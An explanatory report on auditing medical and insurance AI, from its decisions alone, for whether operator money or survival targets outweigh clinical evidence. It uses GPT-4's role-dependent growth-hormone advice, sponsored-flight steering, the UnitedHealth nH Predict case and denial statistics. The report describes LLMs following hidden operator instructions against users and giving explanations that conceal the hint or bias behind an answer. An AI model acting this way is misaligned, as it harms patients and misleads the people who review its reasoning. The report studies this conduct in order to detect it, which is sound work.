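# Detecting when medical and insurance AI puts money or survival targets ahead of evidence, from its decisions alone

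## What it means for a medical AI to put money or survival ahead of evidence

A medical AI puts money or survival ahead of evidence when its operator's stake in the answer changes its recommendation although the clinical facts stay the same. The operator is the organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital, insurer or drug company. Operators often have such a stake. An insurer saves money when it refuses care, a hospital earns money when it provides care, and a transplant programme may have to publish how many of its patients are alive a year later. The software helps decide which patients have surgery, which claims an insurer pays, what dose a patient gets and who receives a donated organ. It may be a scoring formula with a handful of inputs or a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that answers questions in words. Outsiders can seldom see the code, the training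 data or the true reasons for a decision, but they can sometimes carry out an output-only audit, which uses only the system's inputs and decisions.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 would recommend growth hormone for a 14-year-old boy. His height has always been at the 10th percentile for his age. In a stimulation test his growth hormone peaks at 8, which is below the US cutoff of 10 but above the cutoff of 7 that many other countries use. He has no known mutation that affects height, and his bones are not behind his age. Treatment would mean about two years of daily injections for little or no extra height. The researchers gave GPT-4 the case three times, telling it to answer as the treating doctor, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, one of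 the co-authors, later described the results for a case of this kind in a talk covered by Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). GPT-4 recommended the hormone when answering as an endocrinologist, but gave a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing it when answering as an insurer's representative. A family that received only the refusal would see respectable medical reasons, with nothing to show that GPT-4 had been told to answer for the insurer.

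### A decision rule with a price in it

Economists have a simple way to write down this sort of conflict for human doctors. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2024), in *First Do No Harm?*, a review of research on how doctors choose treatments, give the doctor a utility that adds the patient's expected medical benefit to a term for other considerations, such as payment. The same idea works for software if the payment gets a weight of its own. The system recommends care when

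B + λG > T

Here B is the expected health benefit to the patient, G is the operator's gain from providing the care (negative if the care costs the operator money), and T is the threshold the total has to clear. The money weight, λ, measures how far a given gain to the operator shifts the decision when the clinical facts stay the same. If λ is zero, the operator's gain doesn't affect the decision.

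Suppose two patients need the same operation, and each can expect 7 extra months of good health from it. The threshold is 6 months. The insurer would pay $1,000 for one patient and $4,000 for the other, because their local hospitals charge different prices. Let λ be half a month of health per $1,000.

| Patient | Benefit (months) | Insurer's gain | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
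| Cheaper hospital | 7 | −$1,000 | 7 (approve) | 6.5 (approve) |
| Dearer hospital | 7 | −$4,000 | 7 (approve) | 5 (refuse) |

For a hospital that earns a fee from each operation, G is positive and the error reverses. Two patients who would each gain only 5 months should both fall below the threshold, but a $4,000 profit from operating on one of them raises that patient's total to 7. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, showed this reversal for ordinary hospital payment. If doctors undervalue benefits to patients relative to hospital profits, a fixed payment per diagnosis can produce too little care, and payment based on costs produces too much.

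G can also be a survival target. If regulators judge a transplant programme on one-year survival, it can raise its survival rate by turning away a very sick patient. When that patient would benefit more from the organ than the healthier patient who gets it, the total benefit to patients falls.

An auditor who can submit invented cases can estimate λ without seeing inside the system. The auditor holds the benefit at 7 months and raises the cost until the system's answer changes from yes to no, which in the example happens at $2,000. With a benefit of 8 months, the answer changes at $4,000. One extra month of benefit offsets $2,000 of cost, so λ is half a month per $1,000. The auditor doesn't need to know T to calculate this. Estimating λ from real claims records is much harder, because expensive patients also tend to be sicker.

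In Currie and colleagues' model, payment matters most when the medical evidence is weak. The doctor sees a noisy signal of whether the patient needs intensive treatment, and the payment shifts the doctor's cutoff for treating by an amount that shrinks with the square of diagnostic skill. Suppose half of patients need the treatment, the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and the payment is worth half as much to the doctor as avoiding a mistake. Among patients who do not need the treatment, a doctor with a poor signal (skill of 1) treats 31% without the payment and 73% with it. With a signal three times as precise, the figures are 7% and 13%. A tilt in software would presumably behave the same way, mostly changing decisions about borderline patients like the 14-year-old, for whom a refusal is also easiest to defend.

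### How a tilt gets in

λ can end up above zero without anyone writing "maximise profit". Yu and colleagues trace how human values enter a medical model through its data, the target it predicts, the cutoffs that trigger action, its later tuning and the instructions it receives in use. Financial goals can enter at any of these points.

Designers often train a system on a proxy target, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, one widely used US care-management score predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were. Such a score can favour people the health system already spends money on, even if nobody intended harm.

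Software can also inherit bias from the past decisions it learns from. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn that tools trained on an insurer's record treat its past denials as correct judgments about which care was appropriate. They single out tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. If an insurer has rejected a certain kind of appeal for years, the tool predicts another rejection, which gives the insurer a reason to keep rejecting such appeals.

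A threshold chosen to save money is harder to catch. In the two-patient example, if T rises from 6 months to 7.5 and λ is set to zero, the insurer refuses both patients and saves $5,000. The decision no longer depends on price, so a test that varies the price would not detect the problem. The growth hormone cutoffs work the same way, since the boy's peak of 8 counts as deficient under the American cutoff and normal under the other. Small shifts also add up. Kohane told his audience that a 3% fall in authorisation rates across the whole system "could redirect billions".

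When a system learns by trial and error, the priority it gives to money or survival can come from its reward function, the formula that scores each attempt during training. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an LLM to diagnose abdominal pain by ordering tests one at a time. It earned a reward for a correct diagnosis and lost some for each test, in proportion to the price. With realistic prices, the average bill for tests fell from $1,428 to $1,296 per patient, and mean accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.3% to 81.3%. The researchers then set an artificial, extremely high price for the complete blood count, a cheap blood test, and retrained the system. It ordered the test in 2.5% of cases, down from 19.2%, and its diagnostic score (micro F1, which combines missed and false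 diagnoses) fell from 84.1 to 81.9. The penalty does not appear in the system's written instructions, which list the available tests without prices and tell it to order enough of them to reach a diagnosis.

An instruction from the operator is the most direct way to make an AI put money ahead of evidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with flight booking, not medicine. They gave 23 LLMs a system prompt (standing instructions hidden from the customer) that suggested favouring airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Eighteen of the 23 recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it was nearly twice the price. The team also varied the commission and the customer's wealth, then fitted a regression with one weight for the customer's interest, another for the company's income, and a baseline preference for the sponsored flight.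 The weight on company income is closely related to λ. For many models it was near zero while the baseline was high, so their preference for the sponsored flight hardly depended on how much the sponsor paid. Wu and colleagues note that a model which nearly always picks the sponsored flight has little room to respond to a bigger commission. Even so, an auditor should compare some payment with none, as well as large payments with small ones.

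### Cost weighing in the open

A health system can consider cost without cheating its patients. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments England's health service should fund, does so publicly. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine the length of life a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. One year in full health counts as one QALY, as do two years at half that quality.

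For most of its history, NICE generally regarded a medicine as good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. The government decided to raise the range, which is now £25,000 to £35,000. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, a conference abstract, dates the confirmation to 1 December 2025 and the start to 1 April 2026. (An ICER is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs.) A drug that costs £13,000 more per patient than current treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs has an ICER of £32,500 per QALY, which is above the old range but within the new one. NICE expects the change to allow three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. It also publishes its exceptions, such as a range of £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, and says that cost is only one of the factors its committees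 weigh.

In the decision rule, £30,000 per QALY is a published λ. Some patients will go without a drug that would have helped them, but anyone who thinks the figure is too low can read it, check a decision against it and argue with the government that set it. Members of an insurance plan can't do this if their contract promises all medically necessary care while the insurer's software applies a similar price without telling them. The relevant audits look for this undisclosed weighing.

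### Missing reasons and unreliable ones

Decisions often come with no reasons to read, so asking for them, the simplest way to find a hidden λ, often fails. Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of large US health insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorisation (the approval an insurer requires before treatment as a condition of paying) and 44% used it to judge claims. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI. Patients struggle to understand denial letters, which is part of why few appeal. Predictive models also reveal little about what drove a given approval or refusal. Patients of the insurer UnitedHealth, who sued in 2023 over an algorithm called nH Predict, therefore had to challenge decisions whose logic they could not inspect.

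Developers also treat their designs as trade secrets. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or the details of its training. Publishing this information would be of limited help. GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues point out that nobody can map exactly how a query leads to a response in most models of this kind. Courts and regulators can sometimes force the release of records, but a patient with a denial letter rarely can.

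Asking an LLM to explain its answer may not get round this, because the explanation may not match what produced the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Incomplete explanations are the bigger worry for anyone looking for a financial bias.

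Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, deliberately induced such omissions. They recorded the answers of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, then asked again with an added hint that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT changed its answer on 72% of questions, Claude on 77% and Gemini on 82%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still chose the hinted option 80% of the time, so being more open about the hint did not make it resist the hint. The researchers detected mentions with a keyword search, which could miss subtle ones. An exam hint is also only a rough substitute for an insurer's instruction, though both are text unrelated to the patient that can determine the answer.

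*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. The search writes two versions of each case that differ in one feature, then counts the pairs in which the decision flips. If the feature were irrelevant, flips in each direction should be about equally common, and a standard statistical test (McNemar's) shows whether the imbalance is too large for chance. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 loan applications, with a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed. Applicants from minority religions won approval 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it called a debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when rejecting the application, but treated the same ratio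 as outweighed by the applicant's good credit when approving it. The same method would work as a medical audit that varies the patient's insurer and counts changes in decisions about operations.

Unsound explanations have turned up in medicine too. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six LLMs to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions, then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. This figure may undercount the concepts that mattered, because other clues in the case could lead to the same answer after a deletion. It may also overcount them, because some of the changes could be noise. In the study's worked example, deleting "DiGeorge syndrome" counts as changing the answer, although the case as printed never names that syndrome.

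Explanations are still useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that LLMs' explanations of their own choices help an observer predict what they will do next, though the failures it lists include explanations that omit a factor shown to have affected the decision. An auditor can therefore use an explanation to form hypotheses, but not to rule out a bias toward money or survival that the explanation doesn't mention.

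### What decisions can and cannot show

A system's decisions are therefore more reliable evidence than its explanations. If it repeatedly refuses patients at a more expensive hospital and approves otherwise identical patients at a cheaper one, that pattern is a fact about its behaviour, however the system explains it. The pattern does not show why it exists. A designer may have intended it, or may have chosen a poor training target and never checked.

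Differences between systems are even harder to interpret. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with health chatbots, found that how strongly the chatbots urged caution about medication varied widely by developer. The researchers infer that the caution reflects design choices, since neutral readings of the same medical evidence would not differ so much. The variation shows that the chatbots cannot all be following the evidence equally well, but it does not identify which ones depart from it or give any reason to suspect money in particular. Similarly, in Currie and colleagues' model, two doctors with no financial interest will treat at different rates if they differ in skill or in their beliefs about how many patients need treatment.

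Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, express this caution in a few short rules, including "affiliation is not intent" and "configurability is not steering". Their literature search found no study establishing that a deployed health chatbot steers patients towards its owner's services or revenue, and one comparison found LLM answers less commercially biased than ordinary web search. However, their search was not exhaustive, and few people have studied the question. They also argue that a chatbot's output should include more than its text. Two chatbots can give the same sound advice to see a doctor while only one offers a one-click booking at its owner's clinic, and an audit that compares only the text would pass both.

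### Three standards of evidence, and what is wrong with each

An auditor needs an evidence standard, an independent measure of what care the patient warranted, to show that a pattern departs from evidence. The usual standards are clinical guidelines, blinded expert review and the patient's later outcome. A standard matters most for detecting a tilted threshold, because tests based on price can't detect a threshold that treats cheap and expensive patients alike.

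Guidelines are public and quick to apply, but they go out of date and contain value judgements of their own. Until 2021, US guidelines recommended adjusting a common estimate of kidney function if the patient was Black. Hospitals objected that this could delay eligibility for a transplant, among other harms, and a national task force then recommended an equation without race. An audit in 2019 that used the guideline as its standard would have marked software correct for applying the adjustment.

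Expert reviewers can handle the details that guidelines leave out. They should work without knowing what the software decided or who pays, because an AI-written summary can suggest a "right" answer to them, as Mello and colleagues warn. Even blinded experts disagree. The five doctors who rated chatbot answers for Afolabi and colleagues agreed only moderately. Kohane judged 200 pairs of simulated patients himself and compared three LLMs' choices with his own. The models matched him well on straightforward cases but much less well on ambiguous ones, where nobody can say whether the model or Kohane was wrong. The choice of experts also matters, because a panel of doctors who habitually overtreat would find fault with a sensible system. Currie and colleagues describe a study of heart-attack care which found that some doctors habitually treat more aggressively than guidelines advise, and that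 a larger share of such doctors in an area raised spending without any change in survival.

Outcomes are also a misleading standard, although they look the most objective, because records show only what happened after the decision someone made, not what would have happened after the other one. Comparing decision-makers is difficult too, because their patients may differ. Currie and colleagues explain this problem using scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. One doctor's scans may find clots more often than another's simply because that doctor sees sicker patients, even if both apply the same threshold. Jason Abaluck and colleagues got round this by ranking patients according to how much their recorded characteristics called for a scan, then comparing the least suitable patient each doctor chose to scan. The method assumes that doctors were not acting on important signs missing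 from the records. It also relies on patients with missed clots probably coming back to hospital, so that the error eventually shows up in the data. By contrast, if the insurer refuses growth hormone, the boy's adult height won't reveal whether that was a mistake, because no record shows how tall he would have grown with treatment.

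## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the denial of nursing-home care

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such stays for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, has owned naviHealth since May 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman described the program in *Denied by AI* (2023), an investigation for the health news site STAT. It compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with a database of about six million earlier patients, then gives an expected length of stay and a discharge date.

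The nursing homes are skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy to people recovering from an illness, injury or operation. The disputed stays fall under Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private plans a fixed amount per member to cover older and disabled people. Because the payment is fixed, each extra day in a facility costs the insurer money. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the average cost to traditional Medicare in 2022 at about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Medicare Advantage insurers negotiate their own prices, but the gap is probably similar.

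One document in the subcommittee's report concerns a patient who entered a facility in June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. The program projected that the patient would need 16.6 days of care, based on the experience of "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

A single case from a lawyer can't establish that staff generally treat the forecast as a limit, but an auditor could look for this practice using only the predicted and actual discharge dates. Similar patients need stays of different lengths, so actual stays should fall on both sides of the forecast if staff use it as a guide. Stays will instead bunch at the predicted date, with few running past it, if staff treat it as a limit. The bunching would also make the program look very accurate, because the insurer would be ending stays on the predicted date.

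Ross and Herman reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of nH Predict's projection in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. For a projection of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. No stay counted in whole days could meet that target, so it presumably applied to an average across many patients. If so, a case manager who let one patient stay an extra week would have had to shorten other patients' stays to make up for it.

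### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint his family later filed, he spent about a month in a nursing home before his doctor judged him ready for physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for 19 days of therapy and then stopped, saying he could safely go home. The family appealed and lost. They paid roughly $150,000 for his care themselves until he died in July 2023.

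That November his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, asking to represent everyone in the same position. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to refuse care that the plans covered. They also allege that the companies knew the program had a 90% error rate and counted on few patients appealing.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes the program as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and says its coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules and the terms of the plan. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) notes that UnitedHealth called the plaintiffs' view a "faulty premise", and leaves the question for a later stage of the case.

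The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Staff can make every decision themselves and still follow the program almost every time if their managers judge them on how closely they match it. The staff's targets and appraisals would therefore be better evidence of nH Predict's influence than its code.

Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrides several of the lawsuit's state-law claims, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. He limited the contract claims to the terms of UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends on whether they did, and a jury could find for the patients without ruling that any particular denial was medically wrong.

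As of early December 2026, the case has not reached trial. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. A discovery order of March 2026 entitles the plaintiffs to documents about nH Predict's development and use, but not to its source code.

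The two sides are also arguing about damages. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for plans that promised human review. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which bars lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the request came too late.

### What the Senate subcommittee found

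The subcommittee's majority staff obtained figures that insurers do not have to publish. They show how often the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused prior authorisation for admission to skilled nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation facilities (which provide intensive therapy after events such as strokes) and long-term acute care hospitals (which treat critically ill patients for weeks). The table gives initial denials as a share of requests.

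| Insurer | Facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare | Rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare | Long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana | Skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana | Rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
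| Humana | Long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS | Skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS | Rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS | Long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's combined denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. The increase barely showed in its published denial rate, which covers every kind of treatment and rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, because these facilities account for a small part of all requests.

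UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict on 1 July 2019, and naviHealth took over managing its members' nursing-home care in 2021. The rise in denials fits those dates, but the timing alone doesn't show that the program caused it. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota came close to blaming the program in its March 2026 order, where it remarked that the Senate report confirmed that the denial rate more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

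### Did nH Predict cause the rise?

The subcommittee's figures count refusals to admit patients, whereas the Lokken lawsuit concerns decisions to stop paying for patients already admitted. The subcommittee published no figures on stopped payments. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. Notes in a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth suggest otherwise. They describe a coordinator completing nH Predict in hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealth says the notes are wrong if they mean that the program decided admissions. If nH Predict did not decide admissions, the subcommittee's figures, which are the best known in the dispute, do not measure the program's effect.

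If nH Predict did drive denials of admission, however, they should have risen most in skilled nursing. UnitedHealth has given the court a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use the program for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care.

Whether denials rose more for skilled nursing than for the other two types of care depends on how the rise is measured. The denial rate rose by 11 percentage points for skilled nursing, 28 for rehabilitation and 30 for long-term acute care, so skilled nursing rose least in absolute terms. In relative terms it rose most, to nine times its starting rate compared with about 1.6 times for the others, but a rate that starts at 54% cannot grow ninefold. Statisticians often avoid this problem by comparing odds, here the number of denials for each approval. The odds rose about tenfold for skilled nursing, threefold for rehabilitation and fourfold for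 long-term acute care. That leaves some extra rise in skilled nursing that the program might explain, but the evidence is weak because the conclusion reverses with the choice of measure.

The counts of denials are more informative. Multiplying UnitedHealthcare's denial rates by its numbers of requests gives about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, and about 40% of these additional denials were for rehabilitation or long-term acute care. If the sworn statement is accurate for those years, something other than nH Predict caused that 40%, and it could easily have affected skilled nursing too. But the statement is in the present tense and dates from the current litigation, so it may not describe those years. If coordinators used nH Predict in hospital to choose placements, it could also have steered patients away from rehabilitation before anyone used it in rehabilitation facilities.

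The other insurers' denial rates make the program look even less decisive. Humana has had a contract with naviHealth since August 2017, covering the same software under its earlier name, LiveSafe. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. The program may have raised Humana's denials when it was introduced, since there are no figures from before 2017, but the later rates show that an insurer could work with naviHealth for years without a surge in these denials. CVS refused a larger share of skilled nursing requests than UnitedHealthcare in all four years.

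Changes in staff are another plausible explanation. When naviHealth took over the work, UnitedHealthcare's members got new reviewers and procedures as well as new software. Training alone might raise denial rates. In November and December 2021, Humana held sessions on long-term acute care for more than 100 reviewers at a time. The correct answer to both sample cases was to deny the request, and the December session stressed that long-term acute care hospitals are a "high cost intervention". The denial rate then rose from 49.5% to 61.4%, but the subcommittee had no evidence of how far Humana used predictive software to deny requests. Part of the rise was a return to normal after the pandemic, since the rate had been 57.3% in 2019.

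UnitedHealthcare was testing other software at the same time, including a model in early 2021 that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. Minutes of an internal committee record faster reviews and more denials, and attribute the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. If the minutes are right, some of the extra denials corrected earlier mistakes, but an auditor would see a higher denial rate either way.

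UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing roughly tripled in 2020, and Medicare's rules are a poor explanation for the increase. The rules changed little in these years, except that the government relaxed some admission requirements from March 2020 because of the pandemic, which should have reduced denials.

The mix of cases is harder to rule out, because a shift towards the types of facility that insurers refuse most often can raise the combined denial rate on its own. Humana's denial rates fell for all three facility types in 2020, but its combined rate barely moved, from 20.7% to 20.2%, because requests for skilled nursing, which it seldom refuses, dropped by 38%. UnitedHealthcare's combined rate was not affected in a similar way. With its 2019 mix of facilities, its combined rate in 2022 would still have been about 22.6%.

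Denials may also have risen because UnitedHealthcare's patients changed. The subcommittee argues that Medicare Advantage members did not become less needy, citing evidence that they closely resemble people in traditional Medicare. But the relevant group is only the hospital patients whose doctors requested a skilled nursing place. UnitedHealthcare received about 57,000 more of these requests in 2022 than in 2019 and issued about 31,000 more denials. Weaker requests could explain the whole increase in denials only if more than half of the additional requests were unjustified. That seems unlikely because its membership was growing anyway, but the totals alone are not enough to rule it out.

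A program built to save money can barely change denial rates, so an auditor who watches only those rates could miss its effect. In April 2021 CVS began using Post-Acute Analytics, an AI system for reducing its spending on skilled nursing facilities. Within seven months CVS projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. Its denial rate for admissions to those facilities was 19.0% in 2020, 18.0% in 2021 and 19.7% in 2022. The savings may have come from shorter stays, which is also how the Lokken plaintiffs say nH Predict harmed patients.

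The rise at UnitedHealthcare is therefore good evidence that the company became much stricter about expensive care, but it does little to identify the person or program responsible.

### The Inspector General's reports

In June 2026, the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports that cover more insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* deals with skilled nursing, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* deals with the other two kinds of facility. Both use requests from June 2024 at 19 companies, which insure 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for nursing-home medicine.

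The Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing, 54% for rehabilitation and 65% for long-term acute care, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The refusal rate for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23% across companies. For long-term acute care, CVS refused 80% of requests, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% at the other 16 companies, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

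UnitedHealthcare's denial rates had stopped climbing steeply by June 2024, though they remained high. The rate for skilled nursing was 12.9% that month, against 12.6% for 2022, a difference that could be ordinary monthly variation. The rate for rehabilitation fell from 71.4% to 66%, and the rate for long-term acute care also fell. New Medicare rules that took effect in January 2024 may have helped, since they narrowed the grounds on which an insurer could refuse this kind of care. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that the new reports suggest little has changed since the 2024 investigation and that the disparities have endured or grown worse, but the figures are more mixed than that.

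HHS OIG also compared refusal rates across the organisations that handled the requests. naviHealth processed half of all skilled nursing requests and refused 14% of them. Insurers that did the work themselves refused 11%, and other contractors 9%. This is closer to a test of naviHealth than the Senate figures are, because it compares different reviewers in the same month, but the reviewers may not have handled requests from similar patients. People who already lived in a nursing home had 40% of their requests refused, compared with 11% for everyone else. A contractor with more of these residents would have a higher overall rate even if it refused each group at the same rate as its competitors.

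According to the senators' letter, naviHealth's denial rate for nursing-home residents was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers, so a larger number of residents can't fully explain its denials. The residents could still have differed in health. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, reports that some insurers thought residents could get occasional nursing and therapy in their own nursing home instead, while others said that residents with severe conditions such as cognitive impairment could not take part meaningfully in daily therapy. Either reason might be valid for some patients and an excuse for others. A better test would compare similar patients at a single insurer, some whose requests went to naviHealth and some whose requests the insurer reviewed itself. This would be possible if Medicare regularly collected data on individual requests,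 including the contractor's name, as HHS OIG has recommended.

For-profit plans refused 13% of skilled nursing requests and non-profit plans 8%. This gap is consistent with money influencing decisions, but denial rates also depend on how much care requires the insurer's approval. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and refused 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and refused 4.2%, according to a summary of KFF's analysis in ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026). Both companies therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members. UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times as high mainly because it required approval less often.

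### The "90% error rate"

The most widely repeated number in the complaint, 90%, is an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a federal judge later reversed. It is not an error rate in the usual sense, which for nH Predict would measure the gap between the days it forecast and the days the patient needed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

An overturn rate reveals little about the denials that nobody appealed. Take 1,000 denials, of which patients appeal 12% and win 80% of the appeals. That makes 120 appeals and 96 reversals. If the appeals were all decided correctly, 96 denials were wrong and 24 were right. The other 880 could all have been right, in which case 9.6% of the 1,000 were wrong, or all wrong, which makes 97.6%. In general, if a share *a* of denials goes to appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the share of wrong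 denials lies between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

Based on the complaint's figures, the true share could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Better data narrow this range only a little. The table uses KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* for all types of care and the Inspector General's results for the three kinds of facility.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
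|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All care, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term acute care, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025, and that 67% of appealed denials were reversed. Denial rates ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth (MedCity News, 2026). If patients appealed 11.5% of denials, as in 2024, between 7.7% and 96.2% of the denials were wrong. The 2025 denial rate excludes urgent requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 rate.

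If the appeal decisions were right, insurers wrongly refused at least one in six of the skilled nursing patients they turned down. The average delay from an initial denial is five to six days, according to KFF, and patients often spend that time waiting in hospital.

An auditor can narrow the range only by assuming something about the patients who did not appeal. Appealing takes effort, so doctors and families probably pursue the cases they expect to win. If unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones, the upper limit drops to the overturn rate. Between 13% and 36% of long-term acute care denials would then be wrong, but the upper limit for skilled nursing would still be 95%, which is too high to help much. The assumption could also be wrong, because patients who are confused, exhausted or without family may have strong cases and never appeal, and those who do appeal may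 have more persistent relatives rather than stronger cases.

Appeal decisions do not always show whether the original denial was justified either. A hospital might send a request without the therapist's notes, so the reviewer has no evidence that the patient needs daily treatment and refuses. The hospital then appeals with the notes attached, and the insurer approves. The patient needed the care all along, but the refusal was correct given the information the reviewer had. In internal emails from December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed collecting better clinical information at the start to avoid appeals, which suggests that missing paperwork was a real concern. An insurer can still be at fault if its forms make the necessary information hard to supply.

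An insurer may also reverse a denial for reasons unrelated to the patient. If it rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer. KFF points out that a loss there would hurt the plan's star rating, the public quality score that people use to choose a plan, so the insurer may prefer to reverse the denial first. According to the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed skilled nursing denials in June 2024. Staff who reassessed each case would presumably have upheld more than three in a thousand, so it seems more likely that the company was conceding appeals routinely. The reversal rate would then be weak evidence about each patient's needs, though it raises the question of why a company would issue denials that it almost never defends.

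Relying on appeal results can also undercount wrongful denials. Lokken's family lost their appeal, so a calculation that treats those results as correct counts his denial as correct.

Insurers can change these statistics without making better decisions. In January 2023 a UnitedHealthcare working group considered using machine learning to flag cases resembling those that patients had appealed, with the stated aim of making the right decision earlier. But if an insurer takes more care only with patients likely to appeal, its appeals and reversals fall and it appears to outsiders to have improved, even though it treats everyone else the same as before.

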